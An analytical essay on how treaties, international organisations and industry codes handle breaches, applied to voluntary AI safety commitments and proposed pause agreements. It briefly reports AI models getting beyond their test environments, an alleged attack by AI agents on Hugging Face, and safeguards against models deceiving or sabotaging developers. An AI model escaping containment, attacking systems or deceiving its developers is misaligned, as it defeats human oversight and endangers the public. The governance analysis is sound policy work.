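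If the owners on the lake were states, one night's poaching might well count as a material breach, because the test is the importance of the rule, not the size of the violation, and the closed season is essential to saving the stock. A late weighing probably would not count. All nine other owners would have to agree to end the offender's membership, so a single friend could keep her in by refusing. An owner whose own fishing ground she had emptied could suspend the rules only towards her. The other eight would still have to keep the rules with one another, much as Gilbert's account of joint commitment suggests.

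Courts have been reluctant to let a state treat a treaty as ended. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river on its own. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, since the diversion had not yet happened. It also held that the treaty remained in force even though both sides had broken it.

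Contract law reaches a similar result through the doctrine of substantial performance. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had built a country house in New York for about $77,000. The contract specified pipe from a particular manufacturer, but some came from other makers. The pipe was just as good, but when the owner found out, he refused to pay the last $3,483 unless the builder replaced it, which would have meant demolishing parts of the finished house. The court ruled for the builder. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that someone whose default is trivial and unintentional "may hope for mercy if he will offer atonement for his wrong".

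Cardozo allowed two exceptions. A builder who breaks the contract on purpose cannot expect the same leniency. The parties can also agree, in clear enough language, that the owner need not pay unless the builder follows every term exactly. The argument about packages is missing the premise that the parties made such an agreement, and a court will not read one into a contract that lacks it. The doctrine fits a regime imperfectly because a builder who has finished the house will not have another chance to breach. The owners on the lake also have to consider future breaches, which gives them more reason to respond to a small one.

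### States that lose their vote and get it back

International organisations can suspend a member without ending any treaty. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) counts 95 suspensions since the Second World War, 53 of which followed what it calls political backsliding, which includes coups, rigged elections and serious human rights abuses. Only about a third of the founding charters it examines provide for suspension, but organisations without such a clause have also suspended members.

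A suspended state usually loses its vote and its seat at meetings but keeps its obligations. The African Union, for example, expects suspended members to pay their contributions and obey its binding decisions. Suspension therefore avoids a problem in Barrett's treaty model, where an expelled country can pollute without breaking any rule.

Many suspended states return. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria in 1995, after its military government executed human rights activists, and readmitted it when civilian rule returned in 1999. Caricom, the organisation of Caribbean states, stopped recognising Haiti's government in 2004 after the elected president's removal, and took Haiti back after an election in 2006. The conditions for return are clear and usually concern who holds power. McGillivray and Smith's argument about punishing leaders predicts this pattern. It also predicts longer suspensions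 where citizens find it hard to remove the leader.

Some suspended states return and then offend again. The Commonwealth suspended Pakistan from its councils after a coup in 1999, readmitted it in 2004 and suspended it again in 2007. *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations (1991–2014)* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists two African Union suspensions of Mauritania, for coups in August 2005 and August 2008. Suspension doesn't stop every member from offending again, but permanent expulsion after the first breach would have left the organisation with no vote to take away after the second.

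Most backsliding brings no suspension. Guinea-Bissau had a series of coups and attempted coups after independence in 1974, and the African Union first suspended it for one in 2012. Backsliding is common, which counts against the possibility, raised by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, that suspensions are rare because the threat usually works. Using data from 1980 to 2007, they found that organisations were more likely to suspend weak states, states they had suspended before, and those that committed the worst violations. Punishing repeat offenders and serious breaches more severely fits Ostrom's principle, but going easier on powerful members does not, and it gives weak members a reason to doubt that the rules are the same for everyone.

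These figures are little guide to ordinary breaches of a cooperative rule, such as a tariff above the agreed limit, which organisations mostly send to dispute settlement. Downs explains that one advantage of a formal procedure is that it gives states a shared answer on whether a breach happened and how serious it was. States that retaliate on their own often disagree about both.

Expulsion is much rarer than suspension, and the best-known recent case came after years of milder measures. The Council of Europe's assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and restored them in 2019. When Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council suspended it within days and expelled it in March. Other organisations responded differently to the same war. In *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*,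 Burmester and von Borzyskowski try to explain why some went further than others.

### Greece came back and North Korea left

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gas emissions and let countries trade their unused allowances. To trade, a country needed a reliable system for estimating its emissions. Reviewers concluded that Greece no longer had one after it changed the body responsible for the estimates. In April 2008 the protocol's enforcement branch, a committee of legal experts, suspended Greece's right to trade and asked for a plan to fix the problem. Greece rebuilt its system, passed another review and regained the right to trade that November.

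The penalty was closely tied to the breach, because a country that can't count its emissions may sell allowances it needs itself. The other members therefore had good reason to keep Greece out of the market until its figures were sound. Greece remained a party and still had to meet its emissions limit. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later lost and regained their trading rights in much the same way.

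The Kyoto Protocol was less effective against a larger breach. A country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. Canada was heading far over its limit, and in December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave the protocol. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the penalty could apply. A sanction that rises with the seriousness of the breach works only while the offender would rather accept the penalty than leave.

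North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced it would withdraw. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before that period ended, after talks with the United States. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel and new power plants. That deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty at once, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

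The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not expel North Korea, and the treaty has no procedure for doing so. Expulsion would have released North Korea from inspections, the main thing they wanted from it. They could not agree on whether its withdrawal was valid, and at a meeting in 2003 the chairman kept the country's nameplate so that the meeting would not have to decide.

The milder treatment of 1994 is harder to judge. It kept North Korea's plutonium reactors frozen for about eight years, but it also rewarded the country for threatening to leave. Greece wanted to trade and could easily repair its breach, whereas North Korea wanted what the treaty forbids, so losing membership was not much of a threat. The treaty survived North Korea's departure. That is not unusual, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of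 international organizations?*, doubt that withdrawals generally lead to an organization's death.

### Industry codes with and without a way out

After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. The American industry's main association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt. In its early years, the association did not have outsiders check whether members followed the codes, and it did not expel members that broke them.

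King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical firms. Members tended to pollute more than comparable firms before joining, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that this kind of scheme is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, since firms can benefit from its reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

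Later studies of Responsible Care had mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants and found that those in the programme released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity. In a companion study, they found that the programme had cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company that causes it, while much of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If so, members kept the promises that served their own interests. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify them.

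Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared Responsible Care with the programmes of three other American trade associations, in forestry, textiles and chemical distribution, to see whether the power to expel changes who joins. Their results suggest that programmes without credible sanctions attract the more polluting firms, and that a real threat of expulsion helps keep such firms out. Four programmes are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in much besides expulsion. But if the threat deters firms that intend to cheat from applying, an association may benefit from it without expelling anyone.

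Nuclear power companies went further without relying on expulsion. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. The companies believed that one more accident anywhere could shut them all down, and Joseph Rees took the title of his book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from that belief. INPO's inspectors visit each plant, grade it and report privately to the company. In the period Rees studied, the chief executives also met once a year and learned one another's grades.

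Rees's main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board of directors a scathing report on the company's leadership, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The plant reopened in 1989 under new management. The industry had helped remove the people responsible, while the company stayed a member.

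Expelling the company would have made little sense, since it would still have owned two reactors and the other companies would have lost their means of monitoring them. INPO also had support that few associations have. Its members knew that the regulator could close a plant, and the industry's insurer considered INPO's findings. Without that support, private criticism might have kept failing at Peach Bottom for years.

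The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international scheme, does remove members. It asks governments to publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining, and to let independent groups discuss the figures freely. In 2013 its board removed Gabon for failing to meet the scheme's requirements, and Gabon rejoined in 2021. The board demoted Azerbaijan in 2015 over restrictions on independent groups and gave it time to improve. When the board suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, the country left the next day.

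The United Nations Global Compact is open to companies that promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It has removed thousands of them, nearly always for failing to submit a yearly progress report. For many years, a company that missed the deadline spent a year on a public list of late reporters before it was removed, and it could apply again afterwards. The Compact can easily check whether a report has arrived, so it makes few mistakes about who is in breach. But it may remove a small firm with a good record over paperwork while keeping a company that reports on time and treats its workers badly.

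Industry associations that want to judge members' conduct as well as their paperwork need inspectors. Competition law also makes expulsion harder, because expelling a member can look like an attempt by its rivals to shut it out of the market.

### How often does a first breach end membership?

There is no count of first breaches across these regimes, so the percentage that led to expulsion is unknown. But members did not expel one of their own for a single ordinary breach in any of the cases above. The Japanese villages kept banishment for the worst cases, Russia had been suspended earlier, and even a company that forgot to report to the Global Compact had a year to correct it. The *zanjeras* come closest to an exception, because their by-laws would have allowed expulsion for a single breach.

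Members that lost their place had usually done something that made their other promises hard to rely on. Some stopped reporting or kept out the people who could check on them. Russia attacked a neighbour, which is hard to reconcile with any of the Council of Europe's purposes. Similarly, if an owner on the lake refused to let the warden aboard, the others could no longer tell whether she was keeping to the catch limit or using legal nets, even if they had never caught her breaking either rule.

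Whether members return depends largely on what they lose by staying out. Greece wanted to sell allowances, and Nigeria's new government wanted recognition. North Korea and Azerbaijan had more to gain from avoiding scrutiny than from staying, and both left before anyone expelled them. A threat to end membership has little force against members like these, so the other members need leverage over something else the offender values.

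These regimes may also make leniency look better than it is, because most of them lasted long enough to be studied. An association whose members don't fear the consequences of cheating may close before anyone studies it. Responsible Care survived and kept its members but failed to reduce their pollution, so survival doesn't show that a regime is achieving its purpose. The owners could likewise keep all ten members content for twenty years without expelling anyone and still have hardly any fish left in the lake.

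## What happens now when an AI developer breaks a voluntary safety commitment?

Usually someone complains, the developer disputes the complaint or belatedly does what it promised, and it stays listed as a signatory. AI companies have made several sets of voluntary safety promises since 2023, and like the early Responsible Care codes, these promises included no penalties.

### What the companies have signed

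In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publishing reports on their models' abilities. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". But Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact outline for holding companies to them.

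At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and a few others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The promise therefore specifies what should follow from a dangerous result, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

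On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Each company's compliance is therefore judged by its own auditor and directors. The accord includes no procedure for the other five companies to follow if one ignores these checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only morally binding.

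In December the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of the month each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place and aim for its board committee to have met. These deadlines make a breach much easier to recognise, since a company without an auditor on 1 January has missed one. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies "will aim" to meet the dates and that the accord has no clear penalty for missing one.

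The government task force that oversees the accord told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The chairman of the White House AI task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one that can fine, suspend or expel them, and they take it seriously because most can't trade without belonging to it. AI developers, however, can train models without belonging to such an organisation.

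The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

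| | Does it define a breach? | Who decides? | What follows? | Can a signatory be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023** | No | Nobody | Nothing specified | No procedure |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Only by thresholds each company sets | The company | The company should hold back the model | No procedure |
| **White House accord, 2026** | No, but it now has dates | The company's auditor and board committee | The company should fix the problem | No procedure |
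| **Paris Call, 2026** | No deadlines or common limits | No judge announced | No penalty announced | No procedure announced |

The table leaves out the White House's framework for vetting new models because its terms are secret, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

### What the scorecards measure

Three groups have tried to measure how well companies keep their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched the 16 signatories' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

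Companies scored just over 50 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent and those in the second round 45 percent, although both groups had had more than 15 months to produce evidence.

A low score does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company may have good reason not to describe its defences, and some of the eleven mostly use models that others built.

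A high score can also be weak evidence that a promise changed what a company did. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies like to do anyway because it helps them sell their products.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the promises themselves. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores were not simply the result of an impossible standard. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati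 company that came third with 24 percent.)

Companies lost marks for phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which often appear in the frameworks' passages on pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

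The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators that range from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, collected evidence up to June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

| | Wang and colleagues: evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | Stelling and colleagues: strength of the written framework | Future of Life Institute: overall safety practice |
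|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | C |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| **xAI** | did not sign | 16% | F |
| **Mistral** | did not sign | no framework | F |

Google's scores of 77 and 20 percent are consistent because the columns measure different things. A company can keep most of a vague promise and still have committed itself to very little. None of the three scorecards counts breaches, and none could have done so reliably, because most of the promises include no definition of a breach.

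### Five cases

Some breaches are trivial. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. Anthropic changed its procedures and faced no other consequence. A rule that ended membership for any breach would have given it a strong reason to keep quiet about the delay.

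Google's case is more serious because the delay affected the public. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised in 2023 to publish one for every significant new release. Google at first explained that the release was experimental. It published a short report about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and nothing further happened.

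Google's explanation that the model was experimental would be stronger if only a few testers had been able to use it, but the public could use it too. The commitments didn't say how soon a report had to appear, though, so Google could argue that it was slow without being in breach. Requiring the report on the day of release would have ruled out that argument.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing test results, although its draft framework had promised to share them. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report in August. That month it also replaced the draft framework with a final version that no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests had exceeded those thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues note. xAI could say that a draft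 binds nobody. Even so, a company that removes a limit just after passing it gives outsiders good reason to discount the next one.

The clearest breaches received the least attention. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu, that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and never did. The promise had a deadline, and anybody could check whether it was kept. In July 2026, well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. The institute gave them an F and a D-, but no government or fellow signatory imposed a penalty.

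The fifth case is different because a law applied. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group interpreted OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and said OpenAI had not added them.

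OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and said it believed this model could not. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. Critics answered that OpenAI should have clarified its framework before the release. They also doubted its evidence about the model's autonomy, because OpenAI had no definitive test and relied on indirect measures. California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, would not say whether there was an investigation.

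The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and tested its own model against it. It may well have been right about what it had meant. But if companies can always choose the reading of their own promises that suits them, they can protect themselves by writing vaguely. The owners at the yearly meeting could instead agree to interpret unclear exemptions against whoever wrote them, as courts often do with unclear contracts.

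### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic changed its commitment in February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The new version removed the commitment to pause regardless of whether other companies did. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

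Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its tests had also been less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It doubted that one company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards without government help, and governments had shown less interest in regulation than it had expected.

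These are serious reasons, and some concern facts that Anthropic could not have known in 2023. But the pressure from competitors was foreseeable, and a promise to stop is useful mainly because it holds under that pressure. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

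The earlier promise was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had already said in the previous version that it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The company has replaced that promise with one so loose that it hardly needs an exception.

Anthropic did not breach the policy itself, because the policy allowed changes approved by the board. In Gilbert's terms, the policy was a personal decision, which Anthropic could drop, and not a joint commitment. Whether Anthropic broke its promise at Seoul is less clear. It and the other signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Companies could choose those thresholds, but one that reserves the right to continue whatever the test results has kept little of that promise.

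Whether a company explains a change also matters. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which published a long explanation, with xAI and Google DeepMind, which made revisions without clearly explaining them. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. It had promised to notify the police immediately of certain threats, but now said only that it might. An explanation lets critics dispute the company's reasons and is evidence that the company isn't trying to hide the change.

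A company faces little penalty, however, for changing a commitment and explaining why. Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause preserves an agreement because members incur a penalty for using it, whereas Anthropic faced only criticism for its revision. The Future of Life Institute gave it the same overall grade after the revision as before, a C+, and still ranked it first. A company that can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient never needs to break it, so a regime that punished breaches severely but allowed free revision would mostly punish companies that broke rules through carelessness.

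The simplest remedy is to delay any weakening of a promise. If a weaker promise took effect only after six months, and never for a model already in training, a company couldn't remove a limit because its latest model had just exceeded it. It could still respond, more slowly, to what it learned about its tests. The delay would be hardest on a company that had made an honest mistake in its first draft, so a regime might let members make a rule stricter or clearer at once.

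### Fines from outside

Some voluntary safety commitments now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It may still revise the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

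New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, a developer that breaches the duties behind the Code of Practice can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

All three are graded sanctions, and a developer that pays a fine keeps its place in every voluntary scheme it has joined. An attorney general can also collect a fine without giving anything up, whereas a rival that wanted to punish OpenAI would have to find some benefit to withhold, and others might suspect it of wanting to hurt a competitor.

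The American fines are very small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, whereas a European fine of 3 percent would be $300 million. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and a $1 million fine would be about 0.003 percent of that. If releasing a model a week early earns more than the fine, the company still profits after paying it, like someone who pays a $200 charge for a $500 catch.

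California also has no patrolling guards like those at Castellón, who helped make small fines work. A violation of SB 53 may come to light only if a company reports it, an employee speaks out or a watchdog compares two long documents. Still, an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could damage its reputation with customers, investors and other regulators far more than the fine would.

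Legal force may also change what companies are willing to promise. If California can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, a vague framework is legally safer. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy. A company can thus keep its most ambitious promises in a document other than its legal framework. European law partly avoids this problem, because the Code sets out what a framework must contain.

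Governments can also act without relying on a voluntary commitment. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A developer that breaks a commitment may therefore face no response until someone is harmed or officials fear harm, and then face a lawsuit or a ban.

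### Is the response too harsh or missing?

No company has lost its place in any of these schemes for a breach, so expulsion is not being overused now. Almost every case above led to no response or only to criticism. Criticism may have had some effect, since Google and xAI both published their reports after people complained. But it failed with the companies that never produced a framework, and companies could quickly get used to it.

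Automatic expulsion would be a poor replacement. The White House accord requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. If the accord had already been in force with a one-breach rule, it could have lost three of its six members over incidents they had disclosed, while a company that hid an escape would have stayed.

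An expelled developer could keep training models, now without an auditor. Members could stop sharing information with it about threats and safety methods, but that might make its models more dangerous to everyone.

If one developer releases a dangerous model, others may relax their own rules under their frameworks. This is a severe response to low standards, although nobody presents it as a punishment. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own risks against those of their competitors. Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk others have already created, and Anthropic's earlier policy had its clause about lowering safeguards. In the lake example, relaxing the rules corresponds to the last of the seven answers, in which the other nine also go fishing. The offender would not mind this response, and the public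 would bear the added risk.

A company can reasonably refuse to be the only careful one, and Hobbes would have agreed. But the companies have set out no steps between a complaint and a general relaxation of the rules. Without a new law, they could agree on who decides whether a member is in breach, give the member a month to fix it, and publish the finding if it doesn't.

The accord's first test comes on 31 December, the date by which each of the six companies agreed to have an auditor. If one misses it, the other five will know, but the accord does not require them even to mention it.

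## How would agreements to slow AI development respond to a violation?

An agreement to slow AI development is more fragile than an agreement to hire auditors by a deadline, where companies that comply lose nothing if a rival is late. A developer that secretly keeps training while its rivals have stopped may gain a lead, and the rivals may resume training to avoid falling behind. A single violation could then end the agreement for everyone, even if the rules don't require it.

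### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that several AI developers pause together when one of their models proves dangerous. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it, and the other developers would pause work on similar models. They would resume only when the models met a safety threshold.

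A developer violates the scheme by skipping the tests or by carrying on after failing one, but not by the failure itself. The consequences of a violation depend on which of four versions of the scheme the developers have adopted.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer faces if it keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though employees may blow the whistle | Public criticism |
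| Contract between developers | The other developers | A penalty set in the contract |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, which tests everyone's models | Damages for breaking its contract |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigation and fines |

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor strikes a good balance between what would work and what developers might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. They concede that courts often can't force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep training. They suggest linking penalties to revenue, or having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause. The cutoff would stop the training, but only for developers that rent their computers.

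The scheme could also produce costly false alarms, because one failed test stops everyone. If six developers each tested two models a year, and 3 percent of safe models failed by mistake, the chance of at least one needless pause a year would be about 31 percent. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for danger, partly for this reason. They also warn that developers might trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back their competitors.

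One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share safety information, to make pausing a condition of membership. But if the Forum expelled a developer for refusing to pause, that developer might no longer hear when a rival's model had failed a test, and would then know less about the dangers of its own similar models.

### How much of a head start does a violator get?

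Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied agreements relying on AI chips that could prove what their owners had used them for or block forbidden work. To find out when such an agreement would hold, they modelled two rival blocs that can keep to it or race to build more powerful AI.

Each bloc gets 1 point if both keep the agreement. Any detected violation ends it, and both blocs race. If the race ends in catastrophe, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets 0. If the chance of catastrophe is c and the violator's chance of winning is p, the violator's expected payoff is W × (1 − c) × p. The agreement holds if this payoff is less than 1.

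Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning the race might be worth 1.5 points and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10 percent. A bloc would then gain by cheating only if it expected to win more than 74 percent of the time. If winning is worth 2 points, the threshold falls to 56 percent, but if the chance of catastrophe is also one in three, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

Two evenly matched blocs would each have a 50 percent chance of winning, so the agreement depends on how far a violator can get ahead before the other side notices. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A few months of undetected training could therefore change who leads.

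Because a head start matters so much, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if it relied on chips that only report what they have done, rather than chips that block forbidden work. If one bloc finds a way around the restriction, it can race ahead while its rival's chips stay locked. With reporting alone, the rival can respond immediately, although the agreement's collapse could start a faster and more dangerous race.

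Their model may make agreements look more stable than they are, because it treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. They acknowledge that a country would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth half a point, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 61 percent.

The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, a strategy called grim trigger. Aarne and Petrie note that a real violator might regain trust by accepting more intrusive inspections. Under their original numbers, if the other bloc catches the violator when the violator's chance of winning has reached 70 percent, racing is worth about 0.95 to the violator and 0.4 to its rival. Restoring the agreement is worth 1 to each, so both would prefer that. At 80 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to the violator, so it would refuse to restore the agreement.

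Early detection makes it possible to repair an agreement as well as to deter violations. But if violators could always return and keep what they had gained, they would have little reason to comply. To return, a violator should at least have to delete the model it trained and accept closer inspection.

### Two proposals for governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and put large clusters of AI chips under supervision.

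The treaty's article on disputes gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", but expulsion is not one of the listed responses.

Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, countries must first try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. A country that acts must say publicly what would make it stop, and the others agree not to retaliate. A country can act on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews its decision afterwards. But a review can't undo a mistaken airstrike, so the evidence for one would need to be much stronger than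 for a fine or an inspection.

The greatest difficulty is that the countries most able to build superintelligence would also run the treaty. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. It must agree unanimously to order a surprise inspection, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. Each country's own intelligence work might still reveal a violation. But a strike on the other's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat of a strike is more believable against a weaker country.

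Under the draft, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Even after leaving, it remains subject to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wanted these barriers because if one country left, others might follow. They acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

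*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement with a similar limit on training that is easier to leave. Finke assumes that the members are the NATO countries and China, and that none can switch off another's chips. A violator would then mainly lose its reputation.

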